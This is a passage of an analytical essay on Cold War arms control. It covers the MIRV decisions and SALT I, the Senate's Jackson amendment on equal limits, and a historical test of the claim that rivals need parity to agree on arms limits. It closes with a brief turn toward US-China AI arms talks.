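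Kieninger thinks the White House added inspectors to its proposal to make sure Moscow would refuse. Dobrynin thought so too, and Kissinger came close to admitting it in his memoirs, where he wrote that the proposal would give Washington "the positive public posture of having favored comprehensive limitations". But Nixon may have seen inspectors as a demand to trade. In the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* from 1969, he says that his negotiators should raise on-site inspection and, if they give it away, "get something for it". Yet Washington never traded it, even after McCloy's committee and Kissinger's own scientific advisers said that the United States could monitor a ban without inspectors.

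The desire to keep a lead explains most of this behaviour, including the rule against bringing up MIRVs in Helsinki, the terms offered in Vienna and the failure to improve them when the Soviet delegation returned to the subject. It does not show that Moscow would have accepted better terms. Spiers, who favoured a ban, pointed out that the Americans had tested enough to deploy their MIRVs with confidence, so Soviet leaders might refuse any ban that kept them from catching up. They had objected to a freeze in 1964 for much the same reason.

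### Warheads before and after

In 1969 the United States had 1,710 strategic missiles, each able to attack one target. Under plans from March 1970, it would have more than 7,000 missile warheads by 1976 without adding any launchers.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles in 1969, one target each | 1,710 | about 1,250 |
| Warheads on the missiles SALT I allowed, by a White House count of June 1972 | about 5,900 | about 3,700 |
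| Projection of March 1970 for 1975–76, without limits | over 7,000 | up to 3,600 |
| Projection of March 1970 for the end of the 1970s, without limits | | up to 4,600 |

Submarines accounted for most of the American increase, because each Poseidon missile could carry ten or more warheads. Converting part of the Minuteman force would raise its warheads only from about 1,100 to 2,100. The Soviet Union would have fewer warheads, but they were more worrying for the safety of American silos, because Spiers expected 3,300 of the 4,600 to be able to destroy protected targets. The largest Soviet missile could lift seven times as much as a Minuteman.

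Kissinger told senators in June 1972 that the American lead in warheads would last through the five years of the Interim Agreement even if Moscow deployed MIRVs. Kieninger reports that the Soviet Union began deploying them in 1974 and then added about 500 ICBM warheads a year. In some intelligence projections, it would have 14,000 by the mid-1980s.

Kissinger had become alarmed well before then. In March 1973 he told the new head of the American delegation that even equal numbers of MIRVs would make it "a first strike world again". According to the Office of the Historian, he called limits on MIRVs the "central and most difficult issue" in the next round of talks. One option he gave Nixon that April would have stopped the Soviets from putting MIRVs on ICBMs in exchange for the United States dropping plans to put them on 200 more Minutemen. Some officials thought even this was too much to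 give up, Kissinger noted in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*.

In May Kissinger asked Brezhnev to stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles, though the United States already had them on its own. Brezhnev refused, and Kissinger later admitted privately that the American position was "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". In March 1974, by Kissinger's own account in *The Detente Dilemma*, Brezhnev offered him a small advantage of 1,100 missiles with MIRVs to 1,000, but he held out for a larger one. That November the two governments agreed on a ceiling of 1,320 each.

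A few days after that meeting, on 3 December 1974, Kissinger told reporters he wished he had considered "the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully in 1969 and 1970". In 1979 he told the Senate that both countries would have been better off without MIRVs. His regret is somewhat misleading about what he knew at the time, because on 13 July 1970 he had written to Nixon that American ICBMs would become vulnerable once the Soviet Union followed with its own MIRVs. He apparently thought the danger distant enough to accept.

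### A failure or the price of agreement?

Without MIRVs, the Interim Agreement would have been very hard to defend in Washington. If each missile had carried one warhead, the Soviet lead in missile warheads would have been as large as the lead in launchers. The Defense Department's official history treats the higher Soviet ceiling as compensation for American advantages in warheads and accuracy. Kissinger's office noted more bluntly that the deal interrupted Soviet programmes and did "not affect the things we are doing (MIRV)".

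A MIRV ban would therefore have required different limits on launchers. The Soviet Union would have had to scrap hundreds of new missiles, or Congress would have had to pay for hundreds of American ones, and neither was likely in 1972. Krepon (2019), in *SALT I, Fifty Years On*, calls the Interim Agreement "riddled with loopholes" but argues more generally that two governments that distrusted each other had to begin with a partial step. The two countries did not agree to ban MIRVs on land-based missiles until 1993, and Russia abandoned that treaty after the United States left the ABM Treaty.

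This defence works for the bargain of 1972 but much less well for the decisions of 1969 and 1970. In mid-1969 the United States still had more missiles in service than the Soviet Union, although Soviet silos under construction would soon close the gap. A freeze then, with a MIRV ban, would not have left a large Soviet lead in launchers for American warheads to offset. Smith told Kissinger that November that a halt to MIRV tests was probably the only thing Moscow would consider a fair exchange for stopping its missile build-up. By keeping its MIRVs, Washington gave up its best means of limiting Soviet launchers, and it later needed the MIRVs to compensate for those launchers.

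The compensation was also temporary, because the Soviet Union could add MIRVs to its larger missiles while the freeze kept the United States from adding launchers. Leaving MIRVs out made an agreement possible in 1972 but made the next one harder to reach.

### Could talks in the autumn of 1968 have stopped MIRVs?

Garthoff, who helped prepare the American position, believes that Johnson and Rusk would have proposed a complete ban on MIRVs and ABMs if the talks had opened as planned. Johnson's instructions left room for this, since they did not explicitly permit MIRVs and required the delegates to refer to Washington any Soviet proposal to halt testing or deployment. Kieninger adds that both men thought a comprehensive agreement needed a MIRV ban but kept this view quiet to avoid a fight with the Joint Chiefs.

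The technical conditions for a test ban were as good as they would ever be. The United States had only just begun its tests and the Soviet Union had none under way, so a ban would have stopped both before either had a usable weapon. Moscow would also have had less reason than in 1970 to fear that a ban would lock in an American lead.

The political obstacles to a ban were much greater. The Joint Chiefs and Clifford opposed one, and as long as the Soviet leadership wanted a nationwide missile defence, American officials would have insisted on MIRVs to penetrate it. Johnson was also about to leave office, and Nixon let Moscow know that he would not consider himself bound by anything Johnson agreed to.

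The invasion of Czechoslovakia probably prevented an early discussion of MIRVs between the two countries, but the better chance to stop them came in the first half of 1969. An informal pause in testing might have been possible then, since it needed neither a treaty nor the Senate's consent. But it would have lasted only as long as Nixon allowed. That spring, before the talks had begun and with few tests completed, he chose to continue testing, although dozens of senators were asking for a moratorium.

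## The Senate and the demand for equal limits

The freeze left the Soviet Union with more launchers, but Nixon could defend it by pointing to the American lead in warheads. He needed this defence almost at once, because Congress had to approve both agreements and some senators thought the Interim Agreement accepted American inferiority.

### Two routes through Congress

The ABM Treaty needed the consent of two thirds of the senators voting, and the House of Representatives had no vote on it. Nixon sent the Interim Agreement to both houses for approval by joint resolution, which needs only a simple majority in each. He needed their approval because the 1961 law that created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency barred the government from limiting American arms except by treaty or with the approval of Congress. The Department of State noted that the Interim Agreement could take effect only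 if the ABM Treaty did, so a Senate vote against the treaty would have stopped both.

| Date in 1972 | Decision | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 August | Senate consents to the ABM Treaty | 88–2 |
| 18 August | House approves the Interim Agreement | 330–7 |
| 14 September | Senate adds Henry Jackson's amendment on equality | 56–35 |
| 25 September | House accepts the Senate's version | 308–4 |
| 30 September | Nixon signs the joint resolution | |

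The House figures come from Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 566* and *92nd Congress > House > Vote 594*. The two senators who opposed the ABM Treaty, James Buckley of New York and James Allen of Alabama, called it immoral to give up a means of defending Americans, according to the U.S. Army's *SMDC History*. Hardly anyone complained that the treaty was unequal, since it allowed each country two sites and 200 interceptors.

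### Jackson's objection

Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state, was liberal on domestic issues and favoured large defence budgets. His staff included Richard Perle, whom Paul Nitze had recruited in 1969 as an intern for the campaign to save Safeguard. Jackson accepted the five-year freeze but feared that its numbers would become the starting point for a permanent treaty.

The 1972 Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union over a third more missile launchers than the United States, up to 62 modern missile submarines against 44, and 313 heavy ICBMs against none. Jackson told the Senate that 288 of these heavy missiles could each carry a 25-megaton warhead, and the rest could each carry a 50-megaton warhead. His allies put the Soviet advantage in throw weight, the total load a country's missiles can lift, at about four to one.

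The administration replied that these comparisons left out too much. In a briefing on 15 June, which senators quoted in the debate (Congressional Record, *Senate*, 1972), Kissinger said that the two countries had roughly the same number of launchers once bombers were counted. He added that the United States had twice as many warheads, greater accuracy, and aircraft based near the Soviet Union. Because of its geography, he said, the Soviet Union needed three submarines to keep as many on station as the United States could with two. By that ratio, 62 Soviet submarines were worth about 41 American ones, which was the size of the American fleet. He also asked where the United States would be in 1977 without a freeze, given how fast Moscow was building.

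Jackson had a good answer to the point about technology. While it lasted, the agreement guaranteed the Soviet lead in launchers but not the American lead in warheads, and the Soviet Union had caught up with American technology before. Senator Ernest Hollings of South Carolina compared Kissinger's case to defending a contract by citing benefits that the contract did not mention. He also doubted the argument about submarines, saying that Soviet supply ships already supported a fishing fleet off his home town of Charleston and could do the same for submarines.

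Neither man had much of an answer to Kissinger's question about 1977. Rejecting the agreement would not have given the United States any more missiles, and Moscow could have kept building them. Jackson avoided this problem by demanding equality only in the next treaty.

### Four amendments

Jackson's amendment, which had 43 co-sponsors, asked the president to seek a treaty that would not hold American "intercontinental strategic forces" to a level "inferior to the limits provided for the Soviet Union". It also called for vigorous weapons research and warned that supreme American interests could be in jeopardy if five years passed without a fuller agreement and American forces became vulnerable as a result.

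Much of the debate on 14 September was about the word "intercontinental". Jackson meant it to cover ICBMs, submarine missiles and long-range bombers, and to exclude American aircraft in Europe and on carriers. Three opponents offered wider definitions first.

| Sponsor | What a future treaty should make equal | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| William Fulbright | Forces as a whole, on the basis of "overall equality, parity, and sufficiency" | 38–48 |
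| Stuart Symington | All strategic forces, including aircraft based abroad | 38–51 |
| Edmund Muskie | Overall nuclear strength | 35–55 |
| Henry Jackson | Intercontinental forces | 56–35 |

Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force, had visited a base abroad where each pilot was assigned a city. He said that Moscow would never ignore these pilots' aircraft, and that Jackson's wording left "no chance whatever" of a meaningful second agreement. Jackson replied that perhaps a few dozen of the aircraft in Europe could survive a Soviet attack and reach Soviet targets. He also said the United States should not give up missiles at home in exchange for bases it might lose, as it had lost those in France and Libya.

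Muskie had drafted a longer version that listed what negotiators should weigh, including accuracy, reliability, geography and the ability to survive an attack. It described military strength better than Jackson's version did, but it was a worse basis for a treaty. Jackson asked how anyone could verify the reliability of a Soviet missile or freeze its ability to survive an attack.

### Why the White House backed the amendment

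Nixon's White House apparently supported Jackson's amendment, according to a New York Times report of 4 August quoted by the State Department, even though it implied he had signed a bad agreement. As first reported, Jackson's text would have treated Soviet steps that endangered American forces as grounds for ending the agreement, even if the agreement allowed them. The Miller Center's log of Nixon's conversations on 4 August lists a telephone call from Dobrynin to Kissinger, Dobrynin's views and a "clause with potential to negate treaty". The warning that the Senate debated in September was milder.

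The White House then supported the wording of Jackson's amendment but not all of his explanations of it. Nixon's press secretary, Ronald Ziegler, called the amendment consistent with American policy. But on 9 August he said that the government did not endorse Jackson's view that the amendment excluded nuclear forces in Europe, and that this question was for the negotiators.

Senators had different theories about Nixon's motives. Muskie thought he was placating the right wing of the Republican Party. John Pastore of Rhode Island, who voted with Jackson, thought the administration knew it had "picked up the short end of the stick" and would not admit it. He also recalled White House briefings where officials said the United States would fall behind within five years unless Congress paid for the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber.

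These theories are compatible. Nixon wanted hawkish senators to vote for both the agreement and new weapons, and the amendment gave them a reason to do so. The amendment was only advisory, so he gave up little. Its aim was also one he had pursued himself, since by Hollings's account the United States had proposed equal numbers of offensive weapons in August 1970. White House staff told William Saxbe, an Ohio Republican, that the amendment would not materially affect future talks. Saxbe had voted for two of the three alternatives but then voted for Jackson's amendment.

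### Four ways to be equal

The senators agreed fairly closely about the facts. They disagreed about the balance because they measured different things.

| Measure, 1972 | United States | Soviet Union | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers at the baseline | 1,710 | about 2,358 | Soviet Union, by 38% |
| Missile launchers and bombers | about 2,200 | about 2,500 | Soviet Union, by 14% |
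| Warheads, as a ratio | 2 | 1 | United States |
| Missile throw weight, as a ratio | 1 | 4 | Soviet Union |
| Ability to destroy the other society in retaliation | Yes | Yes | Neither |

Launchers are easy to count, but their number is a poor measure of destructive power. Counting warheads is more informative, though a count taken before a war can mislead. Hollings pointed out that a Poseidon submarine with 16 missiles and 160 warheads was a single target for the Soviet navy.

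Throw weight, the payload a missile can lift, matters most for the future because it limits how many warheads a country can deploy. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, but one country's missiles can lift four times as much. If each smaller missile carries three warheads, each larger one can carry twelve of the same weight, so one country can have 3,000 warheads and the other 12,000. According to Muskie, Jackson also wanted rough equality in throw weight, but the amendment did not mention it.

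Fulbright used the last measure, citing estimates that McNamara had given Congress in 1968. An attack of 200 to 400 megatons would kill 52–74 million Soviet citizens and destroy 72–76 percent of Soviet industry. Increasing the attack from 400 to 1,600 megatons would raise deaths by only about half and the share of industry destroyed to only 77 percent. So beyond a certain point, a lead in any of the other measures made little difference to deterrence.

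But two countries can be equally able to retaliate against cities while only one can retaliate against the other's missiles. The OSD Historical Office describes a Pentagon fear that a Soviet strike might one day destroy the Minuteman force, the part of the American arsenal best able to hit Soviet silos. The president would still have had submarines, but their warheads were too weak and inaccurate to destroy silos, so he could have retaliated only by attacking Soviet cities, which would have invited the destruction of American ones.

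American officials disagreed about how serious this danger was. The Joint Chiefs thought in 1972 that a successful attack on Minuteman would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible", and the Air Force considered the threat greatly exaggerated. Fulbright therefore described American security in 1972 more accurately than Jackson did, but Jackson's rule was more practical for a treaty because the two governments could count the weapons he wanted to limit and voters could understand the result.

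### From the amendment to Vladivostok

The joint resolution could not bind Nixon, as Fulbright reminded the Senate. But a permanent agreement would be a treaty, and 34 senators could block a treaty if all 100 voted. Jackson had won 56 votes for equality. According to the official Pentagon history, senior officials considered him the key figure in the Senate on this question.

Before the next round of talks opened on 21 November 1972, American officials agreed to seek an equal combined total of ICBMs, submarine missiles and heavy bombers, with each country free to choose its own mix. They considered totals from about 1,500 to 2,500. They also discussed equal throw weight, but holding Moscow to the American level would have meant giving up the SS-9 and its successor.

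Kissinger had not entirely abandoned unequal limits. Over breakfast at the Pentagon on 30 August 1974, he asked Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger whether the United States could let the Soviet Union have more launchers in return for an American advantage in missiles with MIRVs. Schlesinger dismissed the idea. He wanted what he called "essential equivalence", which included rough equality in throw weight.

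On 24 November 1974, President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed in Vladivostok on the outline of a treaty with equal ceilings. Each country could have up to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers in total, of which up to 1,320 could be missile launchers with MIRVs. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975) has a separate article for each limit.

Symington had been wrong about Moscow, at least on the outline of an agreement. Brezhnev dropped his demand to count American aircraft in Europe, and the United States stopped insisting on cuts in the largest Soviet missiles. The resulting terms set equal limits on launchers but left the two sides very unequal in throw weight.

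The Vladivostok agreement also did little to reduce the arsenals. Compared with the official totals of late 1972, its ceiling of 2,400 launchers and bombers required the Soviet Union to give up about 100 and allowed the United States to add about 200. Muskie had warned that a demand for numerical equality might lead both countries to build up to the same level. Jackson had hoped that equality would come from Soviet cuts, and he attacked the Vladivostok ceilings as too high.

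Jackson's amendment probably made unequal launcher limits much harder to propose after 1972, but he was not the only reason for the equal ceilings. The Pentagon also wanted equality, and American officials had adopted it as their aim within months of signing SALT I.

### The removal of arms-control officials

Jackson also wanted different negotiators. He met Nixon and Kissinger on 30 September 1972, the day Nixon signed the joint resolution, according to *salt abm*, a guide to Nixon's records. The topics in the Richard Nixon Foundation's *Tape 789, Conversation 4 (789-004)* include the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, its director Gerard Smith, Raymond Garthoff and a "possible firing". A log of 13 December from the Nixon Presidential Library and Museum lists Jackson's recommendations about the agency, along with staff cuts, its budget and "disloyalty". These logs list only the topics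 discussed, so they do not show whom Jackson wanted removed.

Early in 1973 U. Alexis Johnson, a career diplomat, replaced Smith as chief negotiator. Nixon let Jackson choose who would represent the Joint Chiefs in the talks, which the Pentagon history calls an unusual privilege. Jackson chose Lieutenant General Edward Rowny for the post, which General Allison had held during SALT I.

Nixon had his own reasons for wanting changes. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, he reportedly told Nitze in 1969 that he did not have complete confidence in Smith. Jackson probably strengthened Nixon's existing distrust, and gained influence over the next delegation in return for his support.

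### Would Congress have accepted limits in the early 1960s?

Congress never voted on a limit on strategic forces in those years, because the two governments never agreed on one. The nearest comparison is the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which the Senate approved by 80 votes to 19, well over the two thirds required. In a 1972 House speech, Representative John Ashbrook quoted one of the 19, Margaret Chase Smith, who recalled that senators who voted against the treaty "were not popular".

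The Senate of the early 1960s was therefore willing to approve a nuclear agreement with Moscow, but the test ban did not require the United States to give up any missiles.

Johnson's freeze of 1964 would have preserved the American lead, so senators might well have accepted it if they had trusted the inspections. Equal forces would have been much harder to get through the Senate, because the United States would have had to scrap hundreds of new missiles or let the Soviet Union catch up. Even in 1972, when the Soviet Union was ahead in launchers, 35 senators voted against Jackson's version of equality, mostly because they thought it required too much of Moscow. In 1964, a president who proposed equality would more likely have had to justify giving up the American lead.

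## Is parity necessary for arms limits?

Jackson wanted the next treaty to set equal limits. Some analysts go further and argue that rivals can limit their arms only when they are already about equal. Chris McGuire, the State Department's lead expert on US–Russian arms control during Donald Trump's first term, made the boldest version of this claim in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* (September 2026). He writes that countries reached every past bilateral agreement on strategic arms either at "overall strategic parity" or after one of them had decided it could not win and should accept a disadvantage. By his account, no leading state has ever given up its overall advantage in such an agreement, and no trailing state has let an agreement constrain its work on a critical technology while it still hoped to catch up.

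McGuire is writing to advise Washington on AI, but his historical claim can be tested on its own. It is too strong as worded, because the superpowers reached several nuclear agreements in the 1960s, when America's forces were far larger than the Soviet Union's. Those agreements required little of either country, however, and his claim is better supported for limits on two rivals' main forces.

### Why only equals might agree

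The argument that parity is necessary assumes that a country that is behind will not accept a freeze, because a freeze would make its inferiority permanent. It also assumes that a country that is ahead will not accept equality, because it would be giving away a lead it has paid for. If both assumptions are true, rivals can agree only when neither has a lead or when the weaker one has given up hope of catching up.

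The weaker country should compare a freeze with where the arms race is heading, not with the present, as the first premise does. If it has 60 percent of its rival's force and expects to fall to 40 percent, it gains from a freeze at 60. It may also accept a freeze because it gets something else in return, or because it needs only enough weapons to retaliate or to defend its own region.

The second premise depends on a lead being worth keeping, but it may be expensive, of little military use or about to disappear. In 1972 Nixon accepted a Soviet lead in launchers partly because he did not expect Congress to pay for more American ones.

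A simple model shows what the two countries need to agree about. Let *f* be the share of their combined forces that the weaker country expects to have after an unlimited race, and *l* the share that the stronger country expects it to have. Suppose that each would give up some share to avoid the cost of the race, *c*₁ for the weaker country and *c*₂ for the stronger. The weaker country will accept any share above *f* − *c*₁, and the stronger will grant any share below *l* + *c*₂. They can therefore make a deal if:

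*f* − *l* ≤ *c*₁ + *c*₂

Whatever their present balance, two countries can agree to limit arms if both prefer the limits to the arms race they expect. Suppose avoiding the race is worth five percentage points of their combined force to each. If the weaker country expects to end the race with 45 percent and its rival expects it to end with 30, they cannot agree, because the weaker country demands at least 40 percent and the stronger offers at most 35. If the weaker country lowers its forecast to 38 percent, it will accept 33, so they can settle on 34, which leaves the stronger country with almost twice as large a force.

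In this model, rivals fail to agree because their forecasts differ, and parity helps because it makes similar forecasts more likely. A deal also becomes possible if the stronger country grows more pessimistic, as the United States did between 1966 and 1972. The model does not account for cheating, and it does not apply if either country thinks even a small lead would be decisive.

### The naval treaty of 1922

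The best-known unequal arms limits are in the Washington Naval Treaty, which the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed in February 1922. It limited the total tonnage of American, British and Japanese capital ships, the largest warships, in the ratio 10:10:6. Although the treaty had five parties, the American and Japanese navies each saw the other as its most likely enemy, so their unequal limits are a fair test of whether two rivals need parity to agree on arms limits.

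Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the conference in November 1921 by offering to scrap all 15 capital ships the United States was building. The country had spent over $330 million on them, and some were more than 80 percent complete, according to *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921). He asked Britain to give up four new ships and 19 older ones, and Japan seven new ships and ten older ones. He also proposed that none of the three countries start another capital ship for ten years.

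Britain had the largest fleet at the time. 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, reports a Japanese estimate that put existing British, American and Japanese strength at 147:100:70.5. Britain still accepted equality with the United States because it feared finishing third if the race continued. The treaty also set no limit on the total tonnage of cruisers, which Britain needed to protect its sea routes.

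Japanese planners thought they needed 70 percent of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific. American planners had made much the same calculation and therefore insisted on 60. Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, who led the Japanese delegation, accepted 60 over his officers' protests to protect Japan's finances and its relations with Washington. In return, he obtained a ban on new fortifications on many Pacific islands. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that this left Japan dominant in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet. Hughes was willing to make this concession because he did not believe Congress would pay for major bases in Guam and the Philippines anyway.

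Britain and Japan fit McGuire's rule reasonably well, since neither wanted to race a richer country. The United States does not fit the premise that a leader keeps its lead. According to the U.S. Navy, President Woodrow Wilson's 1919 plan would have added more than 50 major ships and taken the American fleet past the British one. Voters had since rejected Wilson's programme, so Hughes may have been trading away ships that Congress would not have kept funding. But he also offered to destroy nearly finished ships to be equal with a navy that his country could have overtaken.

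Japanese officers were openly challenging the treaty by 1930, but its unequal ratio lasted nearly 15 years, until the treaty expired at the end of 1936.

### Agreements between unequal superpowers, 1958–1968

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons if the United States and Britain did the same. All three refrained from that November until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell 2023) treats this pause as cooperation that succeeded and then failed. Burr and Montford (2003) attribute its end to pressure on both sides for new tests. McGuire can reasonably leave it out, because the governments had only made parallel announcements, not an agreement. Senator Fulbright made the same distinction during the Senate debate recorded in *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963).

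The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 is harder for McGuire to explain. McNamara told senators that month that American nuclear forces were "manifestly superior". The United States had more than 500 missiles and the Soviet Union a fraction as many, according to Realtime 1960s' *Highlights of Secretary McNamara's Senate Testimony Today*. Fulbright said that every witness except the physicist Edward Teller had agreed that the United States was ahead.

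McGuire counts the test ban as an agreement between equals because it put the same limits on both countries after each had carried out many tests. The Senate debate offers some support for this view, since one speaker thought Soviet scientists believed that their tests of 1961–62 had brought them to "a rough technical parity" in many areas of weapon design. But that is much narrower than overall strategic parity, and Moscow's missile build-up after 1964 showed that it had not given up the arms race.

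A better defence of the rule is that the test ban treaty hardly limited the arms race. In his *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Kennedy (1963) pointed out that underground tests could continue and that the United States had more experience with them than any other country. A critic in The New York Review of Books later complained that weapons designers had gone on to perfect both MIRVs and ABMs through underground tests.

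Some American officers nevertheless thought the treaty threatened their country's lead. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had told McNamara that only tests "in all environments" could keep the United States superior in every area of nuclear technology. General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bomber and missile force, opposed ratification because he doubted the country would stay superior under the treaty, according to NZPA-Reuter's *S.A.C. Head Against Test-Ban Treaty*. By August, though, McNamara could say that the Joint Chiefs supported the decision to seek a treaty. The administration was willing to sign because it expected the United States to stay ahead.

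In 1963 the superpowers agreed to ban nuclear tests above ground but not below it. The balance of forces was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference, but the dispute over inspections can.

The other agreements of these years constrained the superpowers even less. The hotline agreement of June 1963 set up a communications link and limited no weapons. The two governments signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, while the Soviet Union was still far behind in ICBMs, but it did not require either to remove anything from orbit.

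The Non-Proliferation Treaty required concessions from both superpowers. According to McDonnell, the United States gave up its plan for a NATO nuclear fleet, the multilateral force. In return, Moscow tolerated the American nuclear weapons already in West Germany and a new committee in which NATO defence ministers discussed nuclear planning. By November 1966 the two governments had agreed on nearly the final wording of the treaty's first article.

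In 1968 an American broadcaster argued, in a script published as *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* (2016), that the Soviet general staff would never have accepted the treaty unless Soviet leaders believed they had reached parity. But the bargain was struck in 1966, when the Soviet Union was still far behind. McDonnell explains more convincingly that the bargain confirmed existing arrangements, so neither country gained on the other, and that NATO could not easily have hidden a violation.

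### The ABM and INF treaties

The ABM Treaty fits McGuire's rule, since it set identical limits at a time of rough overall parity. McGuire notes that the two sides were unequal in missile defence, as the Americans had better technology and the Soviets had more defences in place. He thinks this mattered little, because Washington had concluded that Moscow could always overwhelm a defence with cheaper missiles.

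The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 abolished a class of ground-launched missiles. According to the State Department history *Milestones*, the Soviet Union had deployed a new missile of this class, the SS-20, during the 1970s, and NATO decided to respond with American cruise missiles and Pershing IIs in Europe.

| Eliminated under the INF Treaty | Soviet Union | United States |
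|---|---|---|
| Missiles | 1,846 | 846 |
| Launchers | 825 | 283 |

The Soviet Union therefore gave up more than two missiles for every American one. The treaty also left out missiles launched from ships and aircraft, in which the United States was ahead. McGuire argues that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, accepted these terms because he had concluded that his country could not afford to continue the arms race.

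Soviet records partly support him. In February 1987 Gromyko suggested separating the SS-20s from the other subjects under negotiation, though he admitted that this would be "a step backwards", according to the Politburo's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* (1987). Moscow later agreed to scrap the newly deployed SS-23 as well, according to documents described by the History News Network. But the treaty also removed American missiles from Europe, so the Soviet Union got something in return for giving up more.

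A country may be slow to make such concessions if it thinks they harmed another country that made them. Leading Chinese military strategists believe that arms control concessions weakened the Soviet Union and contributed to its decline, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*.

### What McGuire's wording leaves out

| Case | Balance at the time | What the parties gave up | Does it fit the rule? |
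|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | American monopoly | Nothing; no agreement | Yes |
| Freeze offer, 1964 | United States far ahead | Nothing; no agreement | Yes |
| Naval treaty, 1922 | Britain ahead in ships afloat, Japan behind | New American ships, Britain's lead, Japan's 70 percent | Partly |
| Hotline, 1963 | United States far ahead | Nothing | Not an arms limit |
| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | United States far ahead | Tests above ground | Only if parity means parity in testing |
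| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | United States ahead | A future option | No, if it counts as strategic |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | United States ahead, by a shrinking margin | The NATO nuclear fleet; passing weapons to others | No, if it counts as bilateral |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Rough overall parity | Nationwide missile defences | Yes |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Rough overall parity, Soviet lead in the missiles concerned | More Soviet missiles than American ones | Yes |

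The two Soviet refusals support the need for parity less strongly than they seem to. In the month that Johnson offered the freeze, McNamara was describing a force able to destroy the Soviet Union and China "singly or in combination", according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*. Moscow understandably objected to freezing that advantage, but it also objected to inspectors in both 1946 and 1964, so unequal forces were not the only obstacle.

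McGuire considers only "bilateral" agreements, which leaves out the naval treaty, the Outer Space Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Strictly, the word should also exclude the test ban, which Britain signed too, but he includes it. His term "overall parity" is even less precise. It lets him treat SALT I as an agreement between equals by weighing the American lead in warheads against the Soviet lead in launchers. That is reasonable, but no one can calculate whether the two balance. In *The Decline of Arms Control*, Pietrzyk (1986) doubted that the two countries could ever establish a reliable parity, because each had to plan for the worst.

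The reasoning also risks being circular. If equal countries sign a treaty, one can credit parity, and if unequal countries sign, one can say that the weaker one must have known it could not win the arms race. No treaty could then count against the rule. Both explanations could fit the INF Treaty, because American and Soviet long-range forces were roughly equal and Gorbachev also wanted to escape the race.

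The rule becomes testable if one measures the balance in advance and looks for evidence beyond the signature, such as internal papers or production cuts, that the weaker country has given up on catching up. Moscow's signature on the test ban then counts against the rule, because the Soviet Union was behind and kept building. The rule can still hold if it excludes agreements that do not seriously limit the weaker country. It then becomes the narrower claim that no country accepts a painful limit on a vital weapon while it still expects to catch up. None of these cases clearly contradicts that claim, but it is partly true by definition, since governments rarely sign agreements they expect to hurt them.

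### Weapons that nobody has built

Several of the limits that unequal rivals accepted applied mainly to future weapons. Such limits are easier to accept because nobody has to scrap a ship or close a missile base, and the two governments may not know which of them would have gained from the weapons. That made it easy to ban nuclear weapons in orbit.

Even a limit on future weapons can worry the country that has to accept it. Teller told senators in 1963 that the test ban would interfere with American missile defence, a field in which he thought the Soviet Union was ahead. According to Time's *Defense*, McNamara replied that only two of the six main design problems, warhead technology and resistance to radar blackout, depended on atmospheric tests.

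A leader may refuse any limit on a weapon if they expect their country to build it first. Nixon would not stop MIRVs in 1969, before either country had deployed any. Reagan likewise refused to give up the Strategic Defense Initiative, his plan for a missile defence, when it was still a research programme. In *National Security Decision Directive 260* he complained that Moscow had made every other nuclear agreement at the October 1986 Reykjavik summit depend on "killing" it. One country's expectation of gaining far more from a weapon therefore seems to matter more than whether anyone has built it.

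### Necessary, sufficient and too few cases

Parity is not sufficient for an agreement. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, set identical limits for both countries, but it expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes this to Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's nuclear build-up. A third large arsenal also makes parity harder to define. If each of three countries insists on matching the other two combined, all three can be satisfied only if none of them has any weapons.

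Parity is not necessary for arms limits in general, as the naval treaty and the test ban show. It may be close to necessary for a lasting cap on two rivals' most important weapons. SALT II, START and New START all set equal ceilings, and unequal ones would have been hard to get through the Senate. But Moscow agreed to discuss such a cap in 1968, while it was still behind, so the expectation of parity can be enough to start talks.

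McGuire lists eight agreements, all between Washington and Moscow, which are too few to support a general law. If the agreements were independent of one another and 31 percent of all such agreements broke his rule, all eight would still fit it about one time in twenty (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). They are far from independent, because the same two governments negotiated them and often started from the limits in the previous treaty. The naval treaty is the main test from outside that series, and there the United States accepted equality with a navy it had the means to overtake.

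## Does the parity argument apply to AI?

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations concludes from his history of arms control that Washington should not expect an AI deal with Beijing yet. He estimates that American labs are six months to a year ahead of Chinese ones and thinks the Chinese government still believes it can overtake them. If no country accepts a painful limit on a vital technology while it expects to catch up, China will refuse. That reasoning is sound but incomplete, because AI differs from missiles in ways that make some limits easier to agree on and others much harder.

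### The gap and the talks in late 2026

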